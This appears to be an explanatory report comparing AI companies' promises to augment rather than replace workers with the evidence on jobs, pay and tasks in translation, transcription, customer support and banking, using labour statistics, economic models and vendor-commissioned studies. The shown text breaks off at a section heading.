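# AI companies' promises to augment workers, compared with what happened to jobs, pay and tasks

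## What is claimed when a tool is said to augment workers, and how can the claim be tested?

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) have long told the public that their tools will help workers and not replace them. This is usually called augmentation, which means that a tool raises what a worker can do while the worker stays involved in the task. Replacement means that the tool does a task, or a whole job, that a person used to be paid to do. An early example of the promise comes from translation. In Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012), the research scientist Franz Och estimated that Google Translate, the company's free, six-year-old translation service, translated in roughly a day what all the world's professional translators produced in a year. He also predicted that "translation experts will be more crucial than ever". Years later Llanos-Paredes and Frey, two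 Oxford researchers, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse where people took up Google Translate more.

Whether these two facts amount to a broken promise depends on what Google promised. Och expected machine translation to encourage people to speak their own languages more and hold more conversations across borders, which he thought would make expert translators more important. He did not mention the number of translators or their pay. Translators can be crucial to contracts and medical leaflets even while their profession shrinks.

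### Four meanings of one promise

"Augment, not replace" can stand for at least four claims. The weakest is that a person stays in the task, for example by reading and signing off a draft the software wrote. The second is only that each worker produces more per hour. The third, which many listeners take the phrase to mean, is that the number of jobs will not fall. Workers may also take it to mean a fourth, that those who keep their jobs will earn as much as before for work that is no worse.

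A claim that a tool makes workers more productive can be true even as jobs and pay fall, as an invented example shows. A translation agency has 20 translators and pays them 10 cents a word. Each translates 2,500 words a day and earns $250, and the agency produces 50,000 words a day. The agency then buys a machine-translation tool and moves everyone to post-editing, which means correcting the machine's drafts. Each translator now finishes 5,000 words a day. The agency lowers its prices, and clients send 60,000 words a day, a fifth more than before, which 12 translators can handle. The agency fires nobody, but over two years eight translators leave and it does not replace them, a process called attrition. It also cuts the rate to 4 cents a word, arguing that correcting is quicker than translating, so each remaining translator earns $200 a day.

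A person still handles every text at this agency, and each person's output has doubled. The company that sold the tool could truthfully advertise both facts. Yet two in five of the agency's 20 jobs are gone, and the remaining workers earn a fifth less while producing twice as many words. The agency would have needed twice as many orders to keep all 20 people at work.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) describes the same pattern among medical transcriptionists, who turn doctors' dictation into written records. According to its *Medical Transcriptionists* page, speech recognition software usually prepares a first draft, and the transcriptionist listens to the recording and corrects it. This is augmentation in the plain sense, but the BLS adds that the technology raises transcriptionists' productivity, "allowing more transcription by fewer workers".

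*Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, a Bank of Canada paper by Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), defines augmentation as technology that makes labour more productive within existing tasks, and automation as technology that moves tasks from workers to machines. In the paper's model, both reduce employers' demand for labour in the short run. A model proves little about any particular occupation, but this one shows that a tool can augment workers without protecting their jobs.

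Jobs and pay can also move in opposite directions. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations, with opposite results. One of the two became "more accessible but less lucrative". More people could do the work, but it paid worse. A promise only that jobs would survive would have been kept in that occupation, despite the lower pay.

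Even careful people confuse the different meanings of "augment". In 2023 the labour-market data company Lightcast issued a press release titled *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement*. In it, one of the company's economists said that AI was not replacing translators, who were using it "to get more done". The evidence was that translation apps had not cut the number of job advertisements for language professionals. But getting more done means higher output per worker, while job advertisements are evidence about hiring. Neither shows what translators earned. One label also doesn't always fit a whole job. The Burning Glass Institute's *Beyond the Binary*, an analysis of millions of job advertisements, found automation and augmentation happening in the same roles at the same time.

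### Who makes the promise and who decides

The vendor, or developer, is the company that makes or sells an AI tool. The buyer is the company that deploys the tool and decides how many people to employ. An impact statement is anything a developer says, before or at deployment, about what its tool will do to jobs, pay or working conditions. In the invented example, the agency, not the vendor, cut jobs and rates. So when a vendor makes an impact statement about jobs, it is usually forecasting other companies' decisions, which it does not control and may never learn of.

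A vendor can describe its tool's design truthfully and still be wrong about how the tool affects workers. It can build software that only drafts and never sends, but it cannot make a buyer keep its staff. But the vendor bears some responsibility for the result, because it sets the price and writes the sales material. If that material offers savings on wages, the vendor has a fair idea of what some buyers will do.

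The people who lose work to a tool sometimes never worked for the business that adopts it. When a restaurant owner with no translators on staff uses Google Translate for a menu, a freelancer gets one order fewer. Hospitals and physicians' offices often send dictation to outside transcription companies, so a hospital that installs speech recognition can accurately state that none of its employees lost a job, even if someone at a contractor did.

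### What a fair test needs

A claim about jobs can be tested only if it has a date, names the workers it covers, specifies an outcome and a time span, and allows a comparison with what would have happened anyway. Och's sentence, for example, leaves out much of this.

The claim about "translation experts" is dated 26 April 2012, which matters because a company that speaks after the event is reporting, not forecasting. It is less clear which workers the claim covers. "Translation experts" could mean salaried translators in the United States, freelancers everywhere, or a few specialists at the top of the trade. Official categories add to the uncertainty because the BLS counts translators, who work in writing, together with interpreters, who work in speech or sign language. If hospitals hired more interpreters while publishers hired fewer translators, the total would hide both changes.

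The claim doesn't specify an outcome to measure. "Crucial" could refer to the number of jobs, hours worked, pay per hour or the rate per word, and "than ever" sets no end date. Forecasts that AI will replace workers often have the same defect and should be held to the same standard. A prediction that a job will vanish "eventually" can never be proved wrong, whereas one that says it will vanish within five years is wrong if people still do it in the sixth.

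The hard part of testing the claim is estimating what would have happened to the same jobs without the tool, which economists call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, and the estimate can reverse the conclusion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* gives 47,950 employed interpreters and translators in the United States, and the May 2023 edition gives 51,560. By raw count, the occupation grew in the decade after Och's post. In an essay for the discussion forum Convoco, however, Frey estimates that about 28,000 fewer translator jobs emerged between 2010 and 2023 than expected without machine translation. Both can be true, because a growing economy with more immigrants and more trade would probably have needed more translators. Frey's estimate is large for an occupation of this size, and it depends on the method used to produce it.

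The opposite mistake is to blame AI for a decline that something else caused. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies, describes Iscenko and Millet's (2026) finding that job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI. But the fall began in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Iscenko and Millet argue that the timing fits rising interest rates better. Anyone who measured only from ChatGPT's release would have blamed AI for a decline that had already begun.

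### Where the figures come from

Most statements about American occupations rest on the BLS employer survey (Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics). Twice a year, the agency and its state partners ask a sample of employers how many people they have in each occupation and what they pay them. The sample includes about 1.1 million workplaces over three years, and the results cover about 830 occupations. No other regular source gives as much detail on both jobs and wages.

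According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the survey excludes the self-employed, does not record workers' ages and leaves benefits such as health insurance out of its pay figures. Each annual estimate pools three years of answers, so a sudden change shows up only gradually. The May 2025 figures, published in the BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), draw on answers going back to November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. Revisions to the list of occupations and a new estimation method in 2021 make long-term comparisons rougher, and the BLS does not encourage them. The figures can support a claim such as "this occupation has halved since 2000", but they cannot show whether a tool that arrived last year has eliminated any jobs.

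The second BLS series comes from its employment projections, which forecast each occupation's employment ten years ahead. Every forecast starts from an estimate of current jobs, including those of the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections Data Overview* explains that the agency combines employer data with figures on the self-employed from the Current Population Survey, which interviews households. Because households report people and employers report jobs, the agency has to assume one job per person when it combines the two. The starting figure is evidence, but the ten-year figure is a forecast that comes with a warning about error, so nobody can use it to prove or disprove a vendor's forecast.

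The two series for translators and interpreters follow. The projections figure for 2023 comes from Slator, a language-industry news outlet that reported on the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) release, and the figure for 2025 comes from the BLS's *Interpreters and Translators*.

| Year | Employer survey (no self-employed) | Projections series (with self-employed) | Self-employed share in projections |
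|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 47,950 | – | – |
| 2023 | 51,560 | 78,300 | 32% |
| 2025 | 52,060 | 73,900 | 28% |

A careless or motivated reader could find either rapid growth or steep decline in this table by comparing figures from different columns. The change from 47,950 in 2011 to 73,900 in 2025 suggests that the occupation grew by more than half, while the change from 78,300 in 2023 to 52,060 in 2025 suggests that it shrank by a third in two years. Both conclusions are wrong because each comparison mostly reflects whether the self-employed are counted.

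The employer survey shows a gain of 500 translator jobs between 2023 and 2025, well within its margin of error, since the standard error for 2023 alone was about 1,400 jobs. The projections series shows a loss of 4,400 over the same two years. Applying the self-employed shares to the totals gives about 53,200 employees in both years, so nearly all of the loss was among the self-employed. Two years of survey data with rounded percentages are weak evidence, but they suggest that counting only employees may miss job losses. Pay data have a similar gap, because the BLS publishes no earnings for self-employed translators, who make up more than a quarter of the occupation.

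Payroll records from companies such as ADP, which process wages for other firms, fill some of these gaps. They follow people month by month and include their ages, so researchers can see whether employers stopped hiring young workers while keeping older ones. The household survey is much smaller, which, as Brookings notes, limits what it can show about narrow age groups. But payroll records belong to the payroll company, cover only its clients' employees, and don't show why a job ended.

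Freelance platforms are websites where clients post small jobs and self-employed people bid for them. Their records cover workers whom the employer survey misses, and show the number of orders and the prices paid, often within weeks of a new tool's release. But a translator who leaves one site may have moved to another or found a salaried job, and people who sell their work on these sites may differ from the rest of their profession.

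Field experiments come closest to showing what would have happened without the tool. A company gives a tool to some workers and not yet to others, ideally at random, and researchers compare the two groups. If the groups were alike at the start, the difference between them is the effect of the tool. This method works well for measuring speed, quality and staff turnover over some months, but badly for measuring the number of jobs, because the company decides on headcount for everyone at once and often after the experiment has ended. An experiment can therefore show that each worker produces more without showing whether the company later needed fewer workers.

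### Why transcription, translation, call centres and customer support

Vendors make promises about every kind of office work, but for most of it the results are not yet known. The record is longer for medical transcription, translation, call centres and written customer support, which speech and language software reached early. *Medical transcriptionists* (2001), by the BLS economist Lynn Shniper, already described transcriptionists who spent less time typing and more time editing speech recognition drafts. Google offered machine translation in the same year, and in 2006 it launched a much better version that learned from large collections of text. In customer service, self-service systems and mobile apps took over simple requests before chatbots could hold a conversation. Each kind of work has statements with known dates, and at least the older ones can now be compared with what followed.

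These jobs consist largely of turning speech or text into other text, or of answering questions that many people ask, so they were unusually open to language software. What happened to them may be a poor guide to what happens to nurses or electricians. The older outcomes also reflect much weaker software than buyers can get today. The official categories fit some of these workers loosely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* puts that occupation at about 2.7 million jobs in 2025, a number that includes people at shop counters as well as those who answer customers by phone, chat or email.

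## Can a tool that makes each worker faster still reduce the number of jobs?

It can, because the number of people a company needs depends on how much work it has as well as on how fast they do it:

workers needed = work demanded / output per worker

Suppose a company gives its 100 customer support workers an assistant tool, software that suggests answers while the worker decides what to send. Each worker then resolves 15% more cases an hour, the average gain that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) measured among 5,172 support workers in *Generative AI at Work*. If customers bring as many cases as before, about 87 workers (100 / 1.15) can handle them all, so 13 jobs are surplus even though the tool never answers a customer itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 15 to 30% as the usual range of gains in real workplaces, and at 30% the same company would need only 77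 workers.

Klinova and Korinek (2021), in *AI and Shared Prosperity*, noticed that some AI firms had begun to describe their products as augmenting people, and warned that "labor-augmenting AI may still be labor-saving". Part of the confusion comes from the term itself. Economists call a technology labour-augmenting if it has the same effect on production as extra workers would, which does not mean that it is good for the people who use it. With the assistant tool, 100 people produce what 115 produced without it, so the company has in effect gained 15 workers, whether or not it has work for them. Weaker demand for workers can reduce their pay, their number or both.

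### When lower prices bring in more work

The company in the example would keep all its workers if it had 15% more work for them. It could get that work by charging less. In a simple model, the elasticity of demand determines whether jobs grow or shrink. It is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, assumes that wages are the only cost and that competition makes companies pass on every saving. The price of a unit of work is then the wage divided by output per worker. When output per worker rises by 15%, the price falls to 1/1.15 of its old level, and the quantity bought rises to 1.15^e times its old level, where e is the elasticity. Dividing that quantity by the higher output per worker gives the number of jobs:

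jobs = 100 × 1.15^e / 1.15 = 100 × 1.15^(e − 1)

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Work demanded (100 = before the tool) | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 87 |
| 0.3 | 104 | 91 |
| 1 | 115 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 123 | 107 |

Jobs grow only if the elasticity is above 1, and even that depends on assumptions in the table that favor workers. If a company keeps the saving as profit instead of cutting prices, customers have no reason to buy more, and it needs 87 workers whatever the elasticity. Wages are also never a company's only cost. If they make up half of it, a 15% productivity gain lowers the price by only 6.5%, and at an elasticity of 1.5 the company needs 96 workers instead of 107. The elasticity would then have to be about 2 to save every job.

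Demand can grow enough to increase employment even as each worker produces more, as it did for cotton cloth. According to Bessen, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption rose a hundredfold, which implies more than three times as much work for people. *Automation and jobs*, a short VoxEU account of the same research, explains that the average adult in the early nineteenth century owned one set of clothing, so people bought far more cloth as it became cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had plenty of clothes, and further price cuts increased sales only a little, for uses such as curtains. The industry that wove most of this cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes some of that loss to foreign trade and most of it to technology and changing demand.

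The elasticity of demand for the same product can therefore start above 1 and later fall below it. Job growth in an occupation during the first years after a new tool arrives is weak evidence of what will happen to those jobs once customers have bought most of what they want.

### When software takes whole cases

An assistant tool leaves a person in every case. Customer-facing AI deals with the customer itself and passes on only some cases. If it takes a share s of the work, the relation becomes:

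jobs = (1 − s) × work demanded / output per worker

If the company also installs a chatbot that handles half of the work and total demand stays the same, the 100 jobs fall to 50 / 1.15, or about 43. The remaining workers are still 15% more productive, and a vendor could describe them as augmented.

The share must be measured in working time, but companies often count cases instead. Software usually takes the easier cases, so those left over last longer. Suppose that half of a company's cases are password problems that take four minutes and half are billing disputes that take eight. A chatbot that handles every password problem takes 50% of the cases but only a third of the working time. The company then needs about 58 people instead of 43. The average case its workers handle now lasts eight minutes instead of six, so without the assistant tool, workers who used to close ten cases an hour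 would close seven and a half, even though they work as fast as before. The 15% gain may also shrink if the chatbot takes the cases in which the assistant tool helped most.

Strong demand may protect fewer jobs when software can fill positions itself. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, where Bessen's formula predicts job growth, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. At elasticities of 4 and 8 it rose by less than one point, because companies grew enough to employ both people and AI. AI did about a third of the work at both low and high elasticities. At the low elasticity, 21.6 fewer people had work, and reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 of those lost jobs. Companies also dismissed about 22 workers in each run, but most of them were hired again. These numbers depend on the simulation's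 assumptions and are not a forecast of losses in any real call centre.

### How demand responds in each trade

In medical transcription, a lower price probably creates little new work. The amount of dictation depends on how many patients doctors see and what records they must keep, and cheaper transcription doesn't lead hospitals to admit more patients. Doctors might dictate longer notes, but the elasticity is probably close to zero. If so, transcription jobs fall almost in step with rising productivity.

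Translation has more room to grow. Clients usually pay by the word, and companies leave a great deal of text untranslated, such as customer reviews or manuals for small markets, because translating it isn't worth the price. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) sets two conditions for cheaper work to raise the demand for workers: customers must buy more as prices fall, and human skill must remain a necessary complement to what the machine does. When a shopper reads a foreign review through Google Translate, more text gets translated but no translator gets work. The effect on translators' jobs therefore depends on how much more text involving human work customers buy as its price falls. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that translator employment did worse where more people used Google Translate, which suggests that new demand did not make up for the lost work.

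Workers can lose income even when their trade gets enough new orders to preserve its jobs. Bessen's formula holds the hourly wage constant, so for translators it assumes that the rate per word falls only as fast as their speed rises. If rates for post-editing fall faster than that, translators earn less per hour no matter how many orders they get.

Customers rarely pay separately for phone or written support, because its cost is included in the price of something else. Suppose that support makes up 5% of the cost of a broadband subscription. Making support workers 15% more productive lowers the cost of the subscription by about 0.65%. Even at an elasticity of 2, the provider gains only 1.3% more subscribers. For every 100 support workers it had before, it now needs 88, compared with 87 if the number of subscribers had not grown. Klinova and Korinek expect that a company with a chatbot might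 also offer help where it offered none before, such as to people browsing its website, but they doubt that this would much change the number of human support workers.

For these customers, waiting limits demand as a price would. If one caller in ten used to hang up before anyone answered, and every caller now gets through, the company has 11% more calls to answer and needs about 97 workers. Shorter waits can therefore save most of the jobs, if the buyer wants them. The buyer could instead use the tool to keep waits as long as before with 87 workers.

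### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models production as a range of tasks, each done by people or machines. In this model, automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers the demand for labour (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, so companies sell more and need more of the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). Companies also invent new tasks at which people are better than machines, which always raises the demand for labour (the reinstatement effect).

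The balance between these effects depends on the labour share, the part of a company's value added (sales minus purchases from other firms) that it pays to workers. Suppose a company has value added of $10 million and pays $6 million in wages, a labour share of 60%. If automation lowers the share to 50%, wages stay at $6 million only if value added grows to $12 million. Software that costs almost as much as the people it replaces displaces just as many tasks as cheaper software but cannot produce that much growth, so a mediocre chatbot can harm workers more than an excellent one.

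New tasks have not always appeared fast enough to make up for those lost to automation. Using data on American industries, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment over three decades to faster automation of existing tasks, weaker creation of new ones and slower productivity growth. New tasks may also go to different people. Klinova and Korinek expect chatbots to create work for software engineers, salespeople and product managers. Most of those jobs require a degree, and because one chatbot maker can serve many companies, they are likely to be fewer than the customer support jobs lost. The displaced support workers live around the world, many of them in the United States, India and the Philippines.

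### Cash machines and bank tellers

People who doubt that automation destroys jobs often cite the cash machine. The chief economist of the investment company Vanguard opened an August 2026 article on AI and jobs with this example (Schickling 2026, *Vanguard Chief Economist*). The best-known version is in *Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015). Machines dispensed cash and took deposits, so the number of tellers needed to run an average urban bank branch in the United States fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks competed for customers by opening more. The number of urban branches rose by 43%, and the number of teller jobs did not fall. Tellers' work also changed, as banks valued them more for their relationships with customers and for selling financial products.

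Bessen's figures for urban branches do not fully explain why the number of tellers didn't fall. Going from 20 tellers per branch to 13, with 43% more branches, would leave about 7% fewer tellers, so something else must have made up the difference. Cash machines probably helped to preserve teller jobs, but banks may also have had other reasons to expand, since changes in American law during those years gave them more freedom to open branches across state lines.

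The trend later reversed. The government's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* (2008) counted 607,960 tellers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* gives 339,200 jobs in 2025, a fall of 44%. The first figure comes from the employer survey and the second from the projections series, but the difference in method matters little because hardly any tellers are self-employed. The bureau projects a further fall of 13% by 2035.

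Cash machines raised each teller's output while banks were opening more branches, but mobile banking reduced the amount of work for tellers, because customers who deposit cheques by phone have less reason to visit a branch. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, by Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, describes a rapid fall in the number of branches over the past decade, after nearly half a century of growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects better machines to let tellers concentrate "on only the most complex customer service tasks", and it gives this as a reason why banks will need fewer tellers.

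Someone who promised in 1988 that cash machines would not put bank tellers out of work would have looked right in 2004 and wrong in 2025. However, a different technology caused much of the later decline in teller jobs.

### Which tasks the tool removes

Pay depends on which tasks a tool automates as well as how many. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) explains why accounting clerks and inventory clerks fared differently after both lost routine tasks to computers. The argument assumes that each worker must be able to do every task left in the job. When a computer automates the easy tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. When it automates the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment grows and pay falls.

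Computers took mostly simple bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them to solve problems. From inventory clerks they took the more skilled work, such as checking prices, and left counting and stocking. Between 1980 and 2018 the two occupations moved in opposite directions, as Autor and Thompson's estimates show:

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay after inflation, 1980 | Hourly pay after inflation, 2018 |
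|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 and measured each task's expertise by how rare and specialised its wording was. Among the 303 occupations studied, those that lost easy tasks tended to have rising pay and falling employment relative to the economy as a whole, while those that lost expert tasks tended to have falling relative pay and rising relative employment. Separately, occupations whose total number of tasks fell tended to shrink.

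Autor and Thompson's model assumes an elasticity of demand above 1, so it leaves out the possibility that customers want no more of the work. They acknowledge that saturated demand is a plausible alternative explanation for the decline in accounting clerks. That possibility matters for support work, where demand responds weakly to price. Making a job easier to enter enlarges the pool of applicants, but companies don't have to hire more people as a result.

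If the argument holds for support work, two kinds of AI should push pay in opposite directions. Customer-facing AI that handles the easy cases should leave fewer, better-paid workers to deal with the hard ones. An assistant tool that gives beginners answers only experienced colleagues used to know should make the job easier to enter and lower its pay. Translators' pay should depend on whether correcting a machine's draft takes as much expertise as translating from scratch. If it does, the machine has removed only the routine part of the job, and the remaining translators should earn more per hour. If clients can hire less skilled people to make the corrections, pay should fall.

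## What have AI companies said about jobs, and to whom?

The best-known promises IBM, Google and Microsoft have made to the public include no estimate of how much faster a tool makes each worker or how much work the software does alone. But Google has paid for detailed estimates of both and offered them to companies thinking of buying its software.

### Workers and the public

In early 2017, IBM adopted the principle that the purpose of its AI was "to augment human intelligence". It stated this in *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*, a post that SwissCognitive (2017) republished that February. Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, told the public that "it will not be man or machine", TechRepublic reported. IBM now states the purpose more firmly, as "to augment, not replace, human intelligence".

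Both versions are about intelligence and don't mention employees. IBM's *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI* explains that augmentation keeps people responsible for decisions. A company could meet that standard by having one person check work that ten people used to do. The 2017 post came closest to discussing employment when IBM offered to help people prepare for "the new kinds of work and jobs that will emerge", but this was not a promise about the jobs they already had.

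On 24 July 2018, Google launched Contact Center AI, software for call centres. In *Empowering businesses and developers to do more with AI*, Li (2018), then Google's chief AI scientist, wrote that AI's greatest potential lay in "complementing and enhancing human skills, not replacing them". She called empowering support workers the product's "true goal". In the same post, she wrote that a Virtual Agent would answer every call first and carry out tasks "all on its own", passing on only the callers it could not help. A separate component, Agent Assist, would then look up useful articles for the support worker. Li's reassurance therefore fitted only Agent Assist, although Google was selling the two components together.

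Quartz wrote on launch day that Google was building technology "to replace some of the work in call centers". Business Insider (2018) asked what would happen to call center workers once the system became as good at customer service as they were.

Microsoft put the idea of augmenting workers into a product's name. When it announced Microsoft 365 Copilot on 16 March 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, contrasted it with older AI that people had been using "on autopilot", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *AI Powered Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Off Impressive Capabilities* (2023). In its launch post, Microsoft (2023) told users that "you're always in control" and could keep, change or discard whatever Copilot wrote. It added that 88% of developers who used GitHub Copilot, a related tool for programmers, felt more productive. These claims promise augmentation only in its two weakest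 senses, that a person stays in the task and that each person gets more done. They don't cover how many office workers will still be needed to approve the drafts.

Companies that sell software to call centres have been more direct. Zoom advertised a webinar, *Will AI Replace Agents?*, that would debunk the "myth that human agents are becoming obsolete". Tony Bates, who runs Genesys, argued the same point in a July 2026 Fortune article, *We can see firsthand how AI is changing — not replacing — work*.

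Robin Gareiss, who heads the research firm Metrigy, says nearly every company that sells AI for customer service repeats the message that AI will assist workers rather than replace them. She says vendors learned during earlier waves of technology that managers dislike buying products marketed as a way to lay off colleagues. Managers who don't mind layoffs still need their staff to use the tool, and people are slow to adopt software that they expect to take their jobs. Vendors therefore settled on slogans such as "AI plus human, not AI minus humans". Gareiss calls this message "not entirely accurate", because AI is assisting some employees and replacing others. She has little to gain from contradicting it, since vendors are among the companies Metrigy advises.

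### Buyers

Google commissioned the consultancy Forrester to estimate what Contact Center AI was worth to a buyer. Forrester's *The Projected Total Economic Impact Of Google Cloud Contact Center AI* (2020) drew on interviews with five early customers to construct an imaginary company with 1,200 support workers and 12 million contacts a year. Four fifths of the contacts are phone calls, and each call costs $5. In the most cautious scenario, the software keeps 20% of calls away from workers by the third year. Forrester credits Google's product with half of the saving:

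12 million × 80% × 20% × $5 × 50% = $4.8 million in the third year

Five years later, Google Cloud commissioned another study of its call-centre software, Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact Of Google Cloud Customer Engagement Suite* (2025). The table gives the main figures from both studies. The savings are three-year totals, discounted to present value.

| | 2020 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
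| Support workers at the imaginary company | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Contacts a year | 12 million | 24 million |
| Contacts that software handles alone by year three | 20–35% of calls, 25–45% of chats | 55%, up from 30% with older software |
| Savings from contacts that no longer reach a worker | $9.5–16.7 million | $21.6 million |
| Savings from workers handling contacts faster | $1.3–3.7 million | $8.7 million |

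In both studies, taking contacts away from workers saves much more than helping workers with the contacts they still handle. By the third year of the 2025 study, the two effects together save 1.89 million hours of work a year, or the work of about 945 people at 2,000 hours each. Forrester prices those hours at $9 each and lists "decreasing labor costs" among the opportunities such tools offer.

But these are projections for invented companies and do not show that any buyer cut jobs. A buyer can use the freed hours to shorten waiting times or move people to other work. In 2020, a retailer's employee told Forrester that 150 colleagues who answered calls would be more useful on the shop floor. The largest saving in the 2025 study, $25.5 million, came from switching off old software. Even so, freed hours save a buyer money only if it pays for fewer hours than it otherwise would.

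The vendor Dialpad offers buyers a Forrester study, *The Total Economic Impact of Dialpad Ai Contact Center*, which models a hypothetical company with 500 support workers. The customers Forrester interviewed wanted to answer more inquiries "without increasing headcount". Forrester values the time saved at $30 an hour, or $4.9 million a year before adjusting for risk, which is the work of about 81 people. A growing company could get that entire saving by hiring fewer people, without dismissing anyone.

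Some vendors charge for each case that their software resolves, so a buyer can compare the price directly with the cost of a support worker. According to HRD's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026), the research firm Gartner predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved case, more than many offshore workers cost today. The head of UJET, which sells call-centre software, uses cost as an argument for keeping people. He told Outsource Accelerator that companies had already tried replacing workers with AI and that the return on investment was "not panning out". This argument for keeping people would no longer hold if the software became capable and cheap enough.

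At least one company openly advertised its software as a replacement for workers. Artisan, a San Francisco start-up, sells software that finds and emails potential customers for sales teams. IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities* reports that the company began putting "Stop Hiring Humans" on billboards in October 2024. Artisan said that its software, Ava, needed "no human input" and cost 96% less than a person in the same role, according to Government Technology's *Who is behind the 'Stop Hiring Humans' billboards in San Francisco?*. The Independent reported that Artisan received hundreds of death threats and hate messages, which suggests that Gareiss's vendors had good reason to avoid the subject.

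### Investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus that lists whatever could harm the investment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted risk factors on 93 of its 335 pages. None of the risks she picked out for Associated Press readers concerned jobs. They included AI that acts without human control, misuse by criminals and a shortage of computing power.

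*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists job displacement as a risk, but only as something that might become a cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti found no mention of deskilling, the loss of ability among people who come to rely on software. He is a business dean at Tufts University who keeps a public register of harms from AI and wants Anthropic to publish a separate statement of risks to people other than investors, so he was looking for omissions. One would expect these omissions, however, because a prospectus exists to protect shareholders.

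Chakravorti also points to a warning in the prospectus that opponents could cite Anthropic's own remarks about the dangers of AI in lawsuits against it. Any company with that worry has a reason to keep its forecasts about jobs vague. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company had shown similar caution about the dangers of AI, playing them down and trying to sound like a normal business. One prospectus is little evidence of what AI companies in general tell investors.

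### Forecasts that AI would replace workers

Some people who build or study AI have forecast the opposite of the vendors' reassurances. Most of the forecasts below come from the trade publications HRD and CXM (*Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction*, 2026). The last comes from an interview by Carey in *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents* (2026).

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
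| Sam Altman, OpenAI, July 2025 | Customer support jobs "totally, totally gone" | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 2030 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI, February 2026 | AI fully automates most white-collar tasks | February to August 2027 |
| Forrester, reported June 2026 | AI eliminates half of current customer service jobs | 2030 |
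| Ashish Nagar, Level AI, July 2026 | Customer service jobs fall by 10–30% | 2031 to 2036 |

Altman made his remark to an audience at the US Federal Reserve. Ten months later, in May 2026, he told audiences in Asia that he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly and completely AI would displace jobs. Employment figures support his retraction. According to HRD, the outsourcing industry in the Philippines, the largest centre for voice support, had about 1.9 million workers at the end of 2025 and expected 1.96 million by the end of 2026.

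Those figures come from the industry's own association, which has also become less optimistic. In 2022 it planned for 2.5 million jobs by 2028. It now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million, and the lower figure would mean fewer workers than in 2025. The association blames AI, changes in what buyers want and competition from other countries. The analyst firm Cavell expects the number of support workers worldwide to grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, about 1.9 million fewer than it would expect without automation. If Cavell is right, Altman was wrong that the jobs would disappear, and so is any vendor's claim that AI would not reduce their number.

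Amodei also changed his emphasis. In 2025 he warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20%. In May 2026, at a briefing on financial services, he cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total demand for it. Demand for labour would rise in this way only if the elasticity of demand were above 1.

In February 2026, Suleyman told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers within 12 to 18 months. In June he pointed out that he had said "tasks" and that this "does not mean jobs". That was true of his wording, but he also narrowed the claim to work such as drafting emails, preparing slides and routine administration, and left complex work to people. The June version is so modest that it could hardly fail, but the February forecast can still be tested in 2027.

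Forrester's forecast is the easiest to check, because it gives a share, an occupation and a date. Halving the number of jobs between 2026 and 2030 would require a fall of about 16% a year, compared with about 3% a year for American bank teller jobs between 2007 and 2025. Nagar, whose company sells AI for customer service, expects a fall of at most 7% a year even in his fastest case. Cavell forecasts growth. A survey by the research firm ContactBabel, which CXM also reports, found that only 19% of call centres considered cutting staff a critical priority. This is weak evidence against Forrester's forecast, because attrition can shrink a workforce without anyone making cuts a priority.

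AI companies can benefit from predicting that their software will replace workers, just as they can from promising that it will augment them, because software that threatens millions of jobs sounds powerful. Executives' forecasts therefore deserve no extra trust for being alarming.

### Different messages from the same company

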